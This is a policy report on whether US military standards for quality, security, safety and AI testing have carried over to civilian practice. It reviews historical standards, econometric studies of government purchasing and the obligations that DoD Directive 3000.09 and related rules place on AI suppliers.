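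The process was slow, and evaluators completed about 20 evaluations in the first seven years. A rating covered a particular version of a product, so a vendor that released a new version might have to go back to the evaluators.

Vendors might have put up with the delay if there had been enough demand. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM gave away a B2 version of its Xenix operating system instead of continuing to market it. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) noted that secure systems were expensive to develop and that the market for them looked small. It proposed broader and more flexible criteria.

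In a Navy experiment, even military users found a message system with strict mandatory control almost unusable. The strictest ratings were also hard to reach, partly because developers could not in practice eliminate covert channels, which are indirect routes by which a program can leak information (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997).

The basic level, C2, did much better. A 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most vendors then put their standard operating systems through the C2 evaluation, and evaluators completed 17 evaluations of all classes in 1994 alone. Civilian customers therefore got the same C2 controls as the government. Such controls are common today, though Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway.

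European governments had meanwhile created their own criteria, so vendors had to pay for two evaluations of the same product. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both sets in 1999 but at first kept the heavy documentation. Independent researchers then began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American part of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features.

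Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products, and neither civilian nor government buyers valued the changes the standard required.

### System safety under MIL-STD-882

The safety standard MIL-STD-882 originated in a series of missile explosions. Leveson (2003) recounts in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within 18 months of the fleet entering service. One missile fell the last five feet while being lowered, because engineers had designed the silo's elevator to raise a fuelled missile for launch but had not considered that crews would also need to lower one.

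Aircraft designers used to investigate each crash and correct its cause, but the Pentagon could not wait for the first accident with nuclear weapons. The Air Force issued a system safety specification for missiles in 1962, and the Pentagon extended the approach to all its branches with MIL-STD-882 in 1969. Contractors had to look for hazards from the earliest design stage, including hazards that arise when every part works exactly as specified. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), the first revision of MIL-STD-882, added probability levels and rules for accepting risk.

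NASA adopted the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Many of the engineers and companies involved had already set up safety programs for military contracts and brought those methods with them.

Other civilian industries developed their own approaches to safety. Makers of airliners set a reliability target for each component, and could learn from past accidents because their designs changed slowly. Nuclear engineers relied on several independent barriers and on the ability to shut a reactor down. Chemical companies, under pressure from insurers, developed methods for addressing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Leveson attributes the differences mostly to the problems each industry had to solve. Individual techniques spread more widely than the standard. Engineers developed fault trees for programs such as the Minuteman missile. The civilian nuclear and aviation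 industries also use these diagrams, which trace an accident back to its possible causes.

Khlaaf and Myers West treat MIL-STD-882 as an example of the agreed risk levels that AI lacks, but some of its numbers did not come from a careful study of what society would tolerate. McAllister and Turner explain in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* that a committee chose the probability levels. The committee had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure taken from munitions work, where it had seemed practically unreachable. The numbers still let a program compare hazards and made a named official responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

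### The reversal of 1994

By the early 1990s the Pentagon had about 31,000 military specifications and standards, according to the White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) blamed them for $300 hammers and a 700-page contract for chocolate-chip cookies. Defense Secretary William Perry said the Pentagon could no longer afford a separate defense industry and could not keep missing commercial advances. Officials had been trying to reduce the number of specifications for more than 20 years, but GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) found only modest success.

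On 29 June 1994 Perry signed the Department of Defense memorandum *Specifications & Standards* (1994). Programs were to use performance specifications, which state what a product must do and leave the design to the supplier. If that was impracticable, they were to use a civilian standard. A military standard became a "last resort" and required a waiver. Officials therefore needed permission to impose a military standard, whereas in the previous section's classifier example the supplier asks to be excused from a military test.

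The memorandum also directed the armed services to reduce oversight by replacing much of their testing and inspection during development and production with process controls and civilian standards. It didn't mention operational testing, which Congress had required by law. Naval nuclear propulsion kept its own rules.

The change in quality management came quickly. Quality Digest's *International Standards* reports that a Pentagon letter of February 1994 had already allowed suppliers to use ISO 9000 instead of the military quality specifications. The Department of Defense's *MIL-Q-9858A (Amendment 3)* (1995) stopped the use of the old standard for new designs and announced that it would be cancelled in October 1996. In a follow-up memorandum, the department extended the reform to existing contracts so that each factory could run one system for all its work. It later counted at least 140 facilities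 that had moved to ISO 9000. ASTM's *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling* describes how civilian bodies also took over statistical methods for sampling goods.

The Pentagon probably lost little by exchanging MIL-Q-9858 for a descendant of the same standard, but system safety had no civilian equivalent. Perry's memorandum allowed exceptions, and MIL-STD-882 survived, although Leveson writes that Perry abolished all military standards and the National Academies confirm that many people read the memorandum that way. A joint government and industry team rewrote the standard in line with the reform, and the next edition, *MIL-STD-882D System Safety*, came out in 2000. It specified what contractors had to achieve and dropped the detailed tasks.

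McAllister of the Air Force and Turner of the defense company Raytheon worked on the next edition and concluded, "We overdid it." Drafts from 2004 onward restored the tasks. McAllister and Turner's complaint is about the instructions to contractors and includes no accident figures, so it shows that specialists thought the standard had become too weak, but not that equipment became more dangerous.

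### Four conditions for spreading

The four histories differ in several ways that might explain why some standards spread and others did not.

| Standard | Did civilian buyers want the same property? | Did a civilian body take it over? | Certification and the product cycle | Was the military a large share of the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Yes: dependable suppliers and fewer audits | Yes: the British Standards Institution, then ISO | The certificate covers a company's system, so a new product needs no new one | For early contractors, but not for most later users |
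| Capability Maturity Model | Yes: a way to compare software suppliers | A university ran it from the start | The rating covers an organisation, not a release | For early contractors, but not for most later users |
| Orange Book | Only the basic controls | No: governments kept control | The rating covered one version, and evaluations were slow | No |
| MIL-STD-882 | They wanted safety, but faced different hazards | No: the Pentagon kept it, and NASA copied it | Safety work ran alongside development | In missiles, but not in airliners or chemicals |

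Military market share seems to matter mainly at the beginning, when companies have to pay for a new practice before other customers ask for it. Pentagon contracts gave companies a reason to pay for software ratings at that stage, but the Pentagon's share hardly mattered once banks and carmakers wanted the ratings for their own reasons. Civilian demand for the Orange Book's higher classes never developed, and the government did not buy enough to make up for it.

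Quality management standards and the Capability Maturity Model also had the advantage of certifying organisations, so a company could release ten new products under the same certificate. The drawback is that a company can follow its procedures faithfully and still make a poor product. Neither standard spread anything like operational testing. Civilian industry adopted ways of managing and documenting work, which are only a small part of what the Pentagon means by T&E.

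### The same conditions for AI in 2026

Civilian buyers want some of what military testers look for. A warehouse owner wants a vehicle classifier that stays accurate when the cameras change, but doesn't need one that can see through camouflage nets. Demand can also appear late. Companies that had no use for mandatory control in 1990 may want something like it now that an AI agent can read confidential records and untrusted web pages in the same session. Information must not leak from one to the other, which is much like the problem Military Airlift Command had in 1970.

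No civilian body has adopted the Pentagon's AI testing manual. ISO's management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, follows the same general pattern as ISO 9001, but it did not develop from the Pentagon's AI rules the way ISO 9000 developed from MIL-Q-9858.

Frontier developers release new models every few months and alter them in between, which is a serious obstacle to rating each version. If an evaluation took a year, as a slow Orange Book process might, customers would have moved to a newer version before the rating appeared. Automated tests could keep pace, and so could a certificate for the developer's development process.

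The military is also a small customer for the largest developers. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements, worth up to $200 million each, are small compared with the civilian revenue of Google or OpenAI. A start-up that sells drone software may depend on the Army, but it has less influence on what the public uses.

System safety may fit frontier AI better than its limited civilian history suggests. According to Leveson, NASA adopted it because space projects, like defense projects, had very complex designs, unproven technology and little opportunity to test. Frontier developers also have complex designs and unproven technology. They can test far more cheaply than missile engineers could, but not under every condition in which their models will be used. However, they have no military safety staff to bring in the methods unless they hire some.

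### What four cases cannot prove

These four standards are well known because they spread widely or failed conspicuously. Historians have not written about most of the 31,000 military specifications and standards, and nobody has counted how many changed civilian practice. If the typical standard had no effect outside defense, these four would give a misleading picture.

The four cases also cannot show which condition made a standard succeed. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. Quality management and the Capability Maturity Model had both civilian demand and a certificate for the whole organisation, so either could explain their success. Civilian demand is particularly hard to judge independently, because the usual evidence that buyers wanted a standard is that they adopted it.

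Much of the testimony comes from participants, including Druffel's institute and Lipner. They knew the work well, but they could not observe what vendors would have done without the Pentagon. Estimating that requires data on many companies, including similar ones without military contracts.

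## Statistical studies of government purchasing

No published study appears to have measured whether defense requirements for AI change the safety of civilian AI products. The closest work on AI companies is *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, for which Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms about the Pentagon as a customer. The survey covered the cost of competing for contracts, intellectual property and whether firms trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, but not whether a defense contract had changed how a firm tested its other products. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), procurement standards influence suppliers that want government contracts, but such suppliers could meet the standards without changing their civilian products.

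Economists have also measured how government money affects private green building, private research spending and the later success of small defense contractors. None of these studies is about AI safety, though some are more closely related to it than others.

### Green buildings in California

Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED) is a private American standard for green buildings. A developer registers a project, earns points for features ranging from bike racks to the clean-up of polluted land, and receives a certificate if the project has enough points. In the 2000s, some Californian cities required their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet such a standard. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined whether private developers in those cities adopted LEED anyway.

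Cities with such policies were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel started with data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. They grouped the cities by population and by the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences, and compared cities only within each group. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose were excluded because no other city was large enough to match them.

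Each year under a policy was associated with 2.1 more private LEED registrations per city, a large difference given that the average city in the matched sample had 7.4 over the whole period. The policies were also associated with 9.2 more LEED Accredited Professionals a year (architects, contractors and others who have passed an exam on the standard). That difference was 22% of the sample average, though the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

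Private developers might have followed because city officials gave green projects quicker permits. Those officials had no say in neighbouring cities, so Simcoe and Toffel looked at 80 cities that had no policy but bordered one that did. These cities gained 0.15 more private registrations and 0.7 more accredited professionals a year than 291 matched cities.

The results are less firm when each city's growth is compared before and after the policy. The increase in the adopting cities is no longer statistically significant, although the increase in the neighbouring cities is. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also begun to qualify faster before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate ahead of the vote could explain this, but another local change that they did not measure could also explain it.

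Simcoe and Toffel favor the explanation that the policies broke a deadlock. Developers hesitate to build green until they can hire people with the expertise, and architects hesitate to study for the LEED accreditation exam until there is demand for green buildings. A city that commits to green public buildings guarantees the first work. If the policies had worked by raising awareness of LEED, the effect should have been greater in greener cities. If they had worked by making supplies cheaper, it should have been greater in small cities with few suppliers. Simcoe and Toffel found neither pattern. They also found that more accredited professionals led to more private registrations, and that each private registration led to about three more professionals. A deadlock requires both effects, but their presence does not prove that a deadlock existed.

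AI safety practices could spread this way only if civilian developers lacked something that defense contracts could create. They may lack independent testing laboratories. For example, the vehicle classifier company might want an outside test of its warehouse software and find nobody able to run one. If the Army paid for the first laboratories, the company could hire them too.

Conditions in construction were unusually favourable, however. Government accounted for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, and LEED buildings earned rents 3% to 5% higher than others. Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their findings to markets where government buys little, the direct benefits are few or the standards are mature. Government buys little from the largest AI developers, but AI testing standards are still unsettled, as green building standards were, so pressure from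 a big buyer is more likely to matter. Simcoe and Toffel also counted registrations, not energy saved. Counting the AI companies that had adopted a military test would likewise not show whether their products had become safer.

### Defense research and private research

Government research funding could displace private research, for instance if both need the same engineers, or encourage more of it. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) estimated which effect is larger, using data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009 and separate records of 12,539 French firms from 1980 to 2015.

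Governments may fund an industry because it is thriving or because it is in trouble, so a correlation between public and private spending proves little. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked for changes in public funding unrelated to an industry's prospects. Defense research budgets fell after the Cold War, and the American budget rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such changes affect aerospace, which always depends on military money, far more than textiles. For the international data, the economists multiplied each country's total defense research budget by the share an industry would be expected to receive, based on American and French figures. They then used only the part of public funding that this prediction explained.

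Moretti and colleagues estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised private research spending in the same industry by 5% to 6%. Their preferred estimate was 5.2%, and its standard error implies a 95% range of about 1% to 9%. By this estimate, $3.0 billion of defense research in American aerospace in 2002 led companies to spend an additional $1.9 billion of their own. They offer several possible reasons. Laboratories and scientific training that the government has paid for can also serve civilian projects, public money may help firms that struggle to borrow, and knowledge may pass between firms.

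As a check on their method, the economists tested whether military wages and non-research purchases also predicted private research spending, and found no correlation. A Pentagon licence for a finished AI model resembles those purchases more than it resembles a research grant, so the main estimate may not apply to it. An agreement to develop a prototype is more like a research grant.

Even for a research grant, the estimate covers the amount of research, not its subject. Suppose AI companies together spend $10 billion a year on research, including $200 million on safety, and defense funding raises the total by 5%. If they divide the extra $500 million as before, safety gets $10 million of it. If they spend it all on faster models, safety gets none of it. Applying the finding to AI safety would require knowing how companies divide the extra money and whether the safety research changes what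 they do before a release.

### Open and conventional Air Force contracts

The US Air Force awards small research contracts through a federal program for small businesses. It traditionally announced narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two approaches for 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

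Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many firms won. Firms that barely won were therefore much like firms that barely lost, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The table gives the estimated effect of winning.

| Outcome after the award | Open competition | Conventional competition |
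|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the program | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 12 points more likely | No clear effect |
| At least one patent | 8.9 points more likely | Less likely, on weak evidence |
| Another award from the same program | No clear effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

The conventional awards had no positive effect on technology, although they were three times as large as the others (about $150,000 compared with $50,000). The margins of error are wide, and Howell and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the effects.

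Among 507 firms that had earlier applied to a conventional competition, winning an open one raised the chance of a later defense contract by about 15 percentage points. The difference therefore does not seem to arise only because open competitions attracted younger firms, more of them from places like Silicon Valley. Conventional topics with looser wording also led to more patents than narrow ones. Together, these findings suggest that the freedom to propose something matters in itself. It lets a firm adapt a product it is already developing for civilian customers, and a contract then helps persuade investors that the military is interested.

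A military test requirement is more like a narrow topic than an open one, since the buyer decides in advance exactly what it wants. This suggests that a detailed Army test is unlikely to change the classifier company's civilian business. But it is only an analogy, because Howell and colleagues did not study tests, which specify evidence about a product rather than the product itself. Some of their measures of success are also military. Anduril, which makes military hardware and software, won an open award in 2019 and at least $756 million in defense contracts by the end of 2023. That is a success for the program but not evidence of spillover to civilian products.

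These studies have not shown that firms that won contracts also tested their civilian products differently. Patents and venture capital are not substitutes for that evidence, because a patent may cover a better test or a faster drone, and investors who have just funded a company may want it to release products sooner.

### Why a test travels less easily than an invention

A company has a strong incentive to reuse an invention. If the Army pays for a method that helps the classifier recognise half-hidden trucks, the company can add it to the warehouse version at little cost and charge more for that version. A field trial with soldiers, by contrast, has to be repeated for each major version and gives the warehouse customer no visible benefit.

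Customers can usually tell whether a product has a new feature, but not how carefully its maker looked for faults. Some of the benefit of testing goes to people who never buy the product, such as a pedestrian whom a warehouse vehicle would otherwise have hit. Both facts reduce what a company can earn by testing more than its customers demand. LEED plaques partly solved this problem for builders, because tenants could see them in the lobby and paid higher rents.

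Practices that government buyers require sometimes carry over into a firm's other work. Samuels (2020), in *Government Procurement and Changes in Firm Transparency*, studied the US Cost Accounting Standards Board, established in 1970, which imposed requirements on contractors' internal information. Firms subject to the board improved their external reporting more than others did. Samuels argues that government monitoring improves a supplier's internal information, which in turn improves its public reports.

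This is closer to AI safety than the studies of innovation are, because the government required a way of working and people outside the contract benefited. A company that must log its classifier's failures for the Army would likewise know more about those failures when it wrote to its warehouse customers. It might not tell the customers about them, though, whereas companies with shareholders already had to publish accounts, which better internal figures could improve.

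### A study that could measure the effect

The Air Force's open competitions would be a good place to measure whether defense testing standards carry over to commercial work, because each round has many winners. The Air Force could randomly choose half of the winning AI companies and add a contract clause requiring a withheld test set and a log of failures. The other half would get the same money without the clause. Random choice matters because companies that willingly accept strict tests may already be more careful.

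Before the awards and again two years later, researchers would record how each company tests its civilian products, without knowing which contract it had. They would note both the tests that companies had added and those they had dropped. They would also buy the civilian products and test them, because a company can change its documents without changing its software.

Suppose the share of companies using a withheld test set for civilian products rises from 20% to 45% among those whose contracts include the clause, and from 20% to 35% among those whose contracts do not. The clause's effect is the difference between the two increases, 25 − 15 = 10 percentage points. The 15-point rise in the second group combines the general trend with any effect of having a contract. Comparing contract winners with firms that narrowly missed an award, as in Howell and colleagues' design, could separate the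 two.

The study would need about 375 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 35% and 45%, or about 100 in each group for a gap of 20 points. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a study of this kind could not measure the effect on them directly and would mostly describe small firms.

If the Air Force later excuses a company from the tests, researchers should still count it under its original contract, because companies that obtain waivers are unlikely to be typical. The estimate would be too low if the practice spread to companies without the clause, perhaps through engineers who changed jobs. Simcoe and Toffel found such spread to neighbouring cities.

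Researchers would need the Pentagon's cooperation because the names of unsuccessful applicants and all the scores are confidential. Howell worked as an unpaid special government employee to carry out the Air Force study. Some of the older evaluation records were destroyed by mistake in 2016.

If the Pentagon refused to assign clauses at random, researchers could study a rule that applies only above a certain contract value. Nathan's *Accounting Disclosure Requirements in Procurement Contracting* does this for a federal law that makes suppliers disclose the data behind their prices. Contracts above the threshold had more competition and fewer cost overruns than those below it. If AI tests had a similar threshold, researchers could compare the civilian products of companies with contracts above and below it, provided that companies didn't keep their contracts small to avoid the tests.

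Researchers could also study a new rule with a clear starting date, such as the one on assessing contractors' cybersecurity in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025). They could compare the security of contractors' civilian systems before and after the rule with that of similar companies outside defense. They would learn about security, not AI testing, but they could begin without waiting for the Pentagon to write a new clause.

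## What the US defense rules require of suppliers

Most American rules on testing military AI apply to Pentagon officials, and a company has to follow them only if an official writes them into its contract. What the company must then prove depends on the wording of the rule, any exemption or waiver, and how the military plans to use the product. The planned use matters most for general-purpose models, because some of the strictest rules apply only to weapons.

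### Which weapons Directive 3000.09 covers

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012, is the Department of Defense's main policy on weapons that can act on their own. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type, such as every tank of one model.

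The directive regulates both kinds but bans neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that many news reports got this wrong. The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or anything that is not a weapon system.

The same software can therefore fall under different rules depending on where the Army installs it. The table shows how the directive would probably apply to the vehicle classifier from the earlier examples.

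| How the Army uses the classifier | Category | Tests under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an unarmed drone, to label trucks for analysts | Outside the directive | No | No |
| On an armed drone, to suggest targets to a soldier who selects each one | Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| On a supervised gun that defends a staffed base against a sudden mass attack by driverless trucks | Autonomous weapon, exempt from review | Yes | No |
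| On an armed drone that attacks any truck of a listed model | Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes, unless waived |

Whether the directive applies to a general-purpose model also depends on how the model is used. It probably doesn't apply if officers use a chatbot to summarise intelligence reports, even if they then choose targets from the summaries, but it does apply if an engineer builds the same model into a missile's targeting system.

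CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this line is out of date and that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, but not replaced. If the Pentagon adopted the CSIS definition, the directive's tests would apply to some commercial AI software that now falls outside them, probably including language models used in targeting.

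### What the tests must show

Congress limited its strictest operational testing rules to major programs, but the directive's testing rules apply to every covered weapon, whatever the contract type and whether or not the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the program.

Testers must first verify and validate the hardware and software, with repeated cybersecurity tests. They must then run developmental and operational tests under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for emergent behaviour, which arises when parts of a system interact in unplanned ways. For a weapon that includes AI, they must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. System safety work must follow MIL-STD-882E, the current edition of the standard that survived the cuts of the 1990s.

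After the first operational trial, the Pentagon collects data from the system, and every later change needs enough new testing to show that critical safety features still work. If an update added a mode that let the Army's drone keep searching after losing its radio link, testers would have to find out how the drone behaves in that mode. If the update also changed how the drone switches between modes, the whole system might need another operational test.

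None of these rules sets a pass mark. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. Programs must also minimise failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The directive doesn't define an acceptable level, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Two programs could both comply even if one accepted an unintended engagement in every thousand and the other accepted one in every ten thousand.

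Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI lacks the agreed risk thresholds of older defense engineering. They are right about commercial AI developers, but the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons doesn't set a numerical threshold either, which complicates their argument. A civilian company that wanted to copy the directive could adopt its rule on retesting every change, but the directive doesn't specify a failure rate to aim for.

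NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does, however, require programs to test the AI in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the revised policy inadequate, notes that "shall" became "will" in the 2023 text. The change seems unlikely to matter much, since the paragraphs on senior approval use "must".

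### Two reviews by senior officials

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, which for a major program begins at a decision called Milestone B, and again before entering service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before the weapon enters service.

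At the first review, officials look mainly at the design and plans. They must verify that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also stop, or request instructions, if it can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area. A test plan and a preliminary legal review must be ready.

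By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The officials also check the training, the controls, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

Approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can require officials to repeat both reviews. A new version of a commercial model could count as such a change, though the directive doesn't specify how much an algorithm has to change to qualify.

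Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if the targets are equipment and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

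The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, saw "a lot of vagueness there" and told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval. The exemption covers use against equipment only, but Breaking Defense noted that enemy tanks usually have people inside.

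The revision also allowed people to supervise defensive weapons remotely. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, and he annotated the new one in *Noteworthy* (2023). He told Breaking Defense that allowing remote supervision was one of several changes that make development easier.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the review's two approvals but not the testing rules, so a weapon that skipped the review would still have to be tested. But the testing rules are Pentagon policy, not law, so the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive them separately.

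### How often the Pentagon has used the review

In 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense offered two possible explanations, that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or that the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. Projects may also have been too early in development to need it. The review does not cover early research and field experiments, and as late as 2023 the most advanced projects, such as the Navy's uncrewed ships, were still at that stage.

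Since the 2023 revision, the Pentagon has declined to discuss individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of unanswered questions. An unnamed senior official said in August 2023 that the Pentagon had started the review process but the details were classified.

Congress now gets more information than the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. That could make officials slower to grant waivers and suppliers a little less willing to count on them. The notification requirement would not cover tests waived under another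 authority.

No weapon had undergone the review by 2019, so suppliers can't have learned much from going through it. The review may still have influenced designs, because a company could avoid it by adding a step in which a soldier selects each target. That step would make the weapon semi-autonomous but somewhat slower, and it would have no obvious use in a warehouse robot.

### How a Pentagon duty becomes a supplier's duty

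Directive 3000.09 assigns every task to an office inside the Pentagon and none to a company. The research office oversees standards for developmental testing, the operational test director does the same for operational testing, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI. The Army, Navy and Air Force must design the weapons and run the trials.

Suppose the Army is buying a classifier for a drone that attacks listed truck models. Before the drone enters service, the reviewing officials need evidence that engineers can correct the software quickly and that soldiers understand its feedback. The Army needs the supplier's help to produce some of this evidence, so the contract would have to require the company to hand over test logs, provide retraining tools and announce each change in advance. If the Army left out those terms, the company could withhold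 these things without breaking any rule, and the Army might own a drone that it could not get approved.

Commercial-item purchases make this problem worse. The directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. But Part 12 generally limits the Army to the technical information the supplier already gives the public, so an official who buys a closed model this way may have a duty to audit it without a contractual right to the necessary data. The Army could instead negotiate an ordinary contract or an other transaction agreement, or choose a supplier that discloses more.

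The rule on retesting changes could also make the military and civilian products diverge. If the company updates its warehouse software every month and the Army needs six weeks to retest each version, the Army can adopt at most eight of the year's twelve updates. The company would then have to support old versions for the Army while its warehouse customers used newer ones. Automated tests, which the directive recommends whenever feasible, would shorten the wait. If they took three days, the company could run them before releasing each update to all its customers.

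### The manual for operational testers

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI supplies much of the method that the directive lacks, including the withheld test set. It is also an instruction to Pentagon staff. Testers must seek access to a supplier's data and methods, but the supplier has no duty to provide it unless it agreed to do so in its contract.

The two documents don't cover the same systems. The manual also applies to AI outside weapons, so it would cover the classifier even on an unarmed drone. But the version issued in December 2024 leaves out generative AI. If the Army put a language model into a weapon, the directive would require rigorous testing of the model, but the manual would offer no approved method. The testers would have to devise a method or borrow one, most easily from the developer's own evaluations.

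### Ethics principles, guidelines and a toolkit

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliability is the closest to a test requirement, since it means that a system should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its life. A general-purpose model has no such use when its developer releases it, so the Pentagon has to define one before anyone can judge whether the model is reliable in this sense.

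The principles are too general for an engineer to apply directly, so two Pentagon offices published sets of practical questions meant to help. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, released its Responsible AI Guidelines in 2021, with worksheets for planning, development and deployment. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office released the Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023.

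One planning question in the Guidelines is whether the team has defined the task, a measure of performance and a baseline for comparison. In the first section's example, the classifier found 90 of 100 military trucks and mislabeled 30 civilian vehicles. Suppose human analysts using the same footage find 80 of the trucks and mislabel 10 civilian vehicles. The classifier then finds 10 more trucks than the analysts but mislabels 20 more civilian vehicles. A team that had not chosen its measure beforehand could count only the extra trucks and declare a success. If it set a limit on civilian errors first, it would have to decide whether finding more trucks was worth the additional errors.

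The Toolkit includes an assessment in which a team writes down "statements of concern" and works through them. For the classifier, one concern might be that soldiers will trust its labels in fog, when it is often wrong. The team would make this measurable, for example by showing soldiers a set of foggy images, ten of them wrongly labeled. If the soldiers caught only four, the team might add a low-visibility warning and repeat the trial. It would record the result and keep checking for the problem once the system was in use.

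Both exercises would suit a civilian product just as well. A hospital could check whether nurses notice a diagnostic tool's mistakes, and a bank could compare a fraud detector with its existing staff. Civilian companies could therefore adopt the exercises easily, but it would be hard to prove that they had taken them from defense practice, since careful civilian engineers already ask such questions.

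The Toolkit is voluntary. The Defense Innovation Unit developed the Guidelines for its own projects, so a company building a prototype for the unit could expect to work through them, but they don't bind the rest of the Pentagon. For AI in weapons, the directive requires Pentagon programs to follow the five principles and the strategy for implementing them, but it doesn't require anyone to use the questions in the Toolkit or the Guidelines.

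It is unclear how many programs still use the Guidelines or the Toolkit in late 2026. Program managers have little legal obligation to use either, and in its January 2026 strategy the Pentagon treats delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

### The defense authorization act for 2026

Congress sets Pentagon policy each year in a defense authorization act. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal year 2026 is the provision most likely to create a direct duty for AI suppliers. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it buys, covering risks such as model theft and corrupted training data. The framework is to become part of the Pentagon's contract rules and its certification of suppliers.

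The Software Engineering Institute helped develop the existing certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, whose levels resemble those of the Capability Maturity Model. Contractors handling sensitive information must meet the level their contract specifies, and outside assessors check compliance at the higher levels. Adding AI security to this scheme would make a Pentagon policy a condition of doing business with the department. Until the contract rules change, section 1513 creates work for Pentagon officials but no new requirements for companies.

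Security requirements are more likely to reach civilian products than most of the tests described so far. If the Army and a warehouse owner use the same trained model, anyone who steals it from the civilian servers also has the Army's model, so the company has to protect both sets of servers. Controls on who may change the training data would also cover everyone who uses the resulting model. A company could avoid this by training a separate model for the military, but that would be extremely expensive for a frontier developer.

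The current certification scheme exempts purchases made up solely of commercial off-the-shelf products. If the Pentagon kept that exemption for AI, a company selling its ordinary model unchanged might escape the new rules, while one that adapted its model for the Army would have to comply. Full compliance would protect a model from theft but would not make it more accurate.

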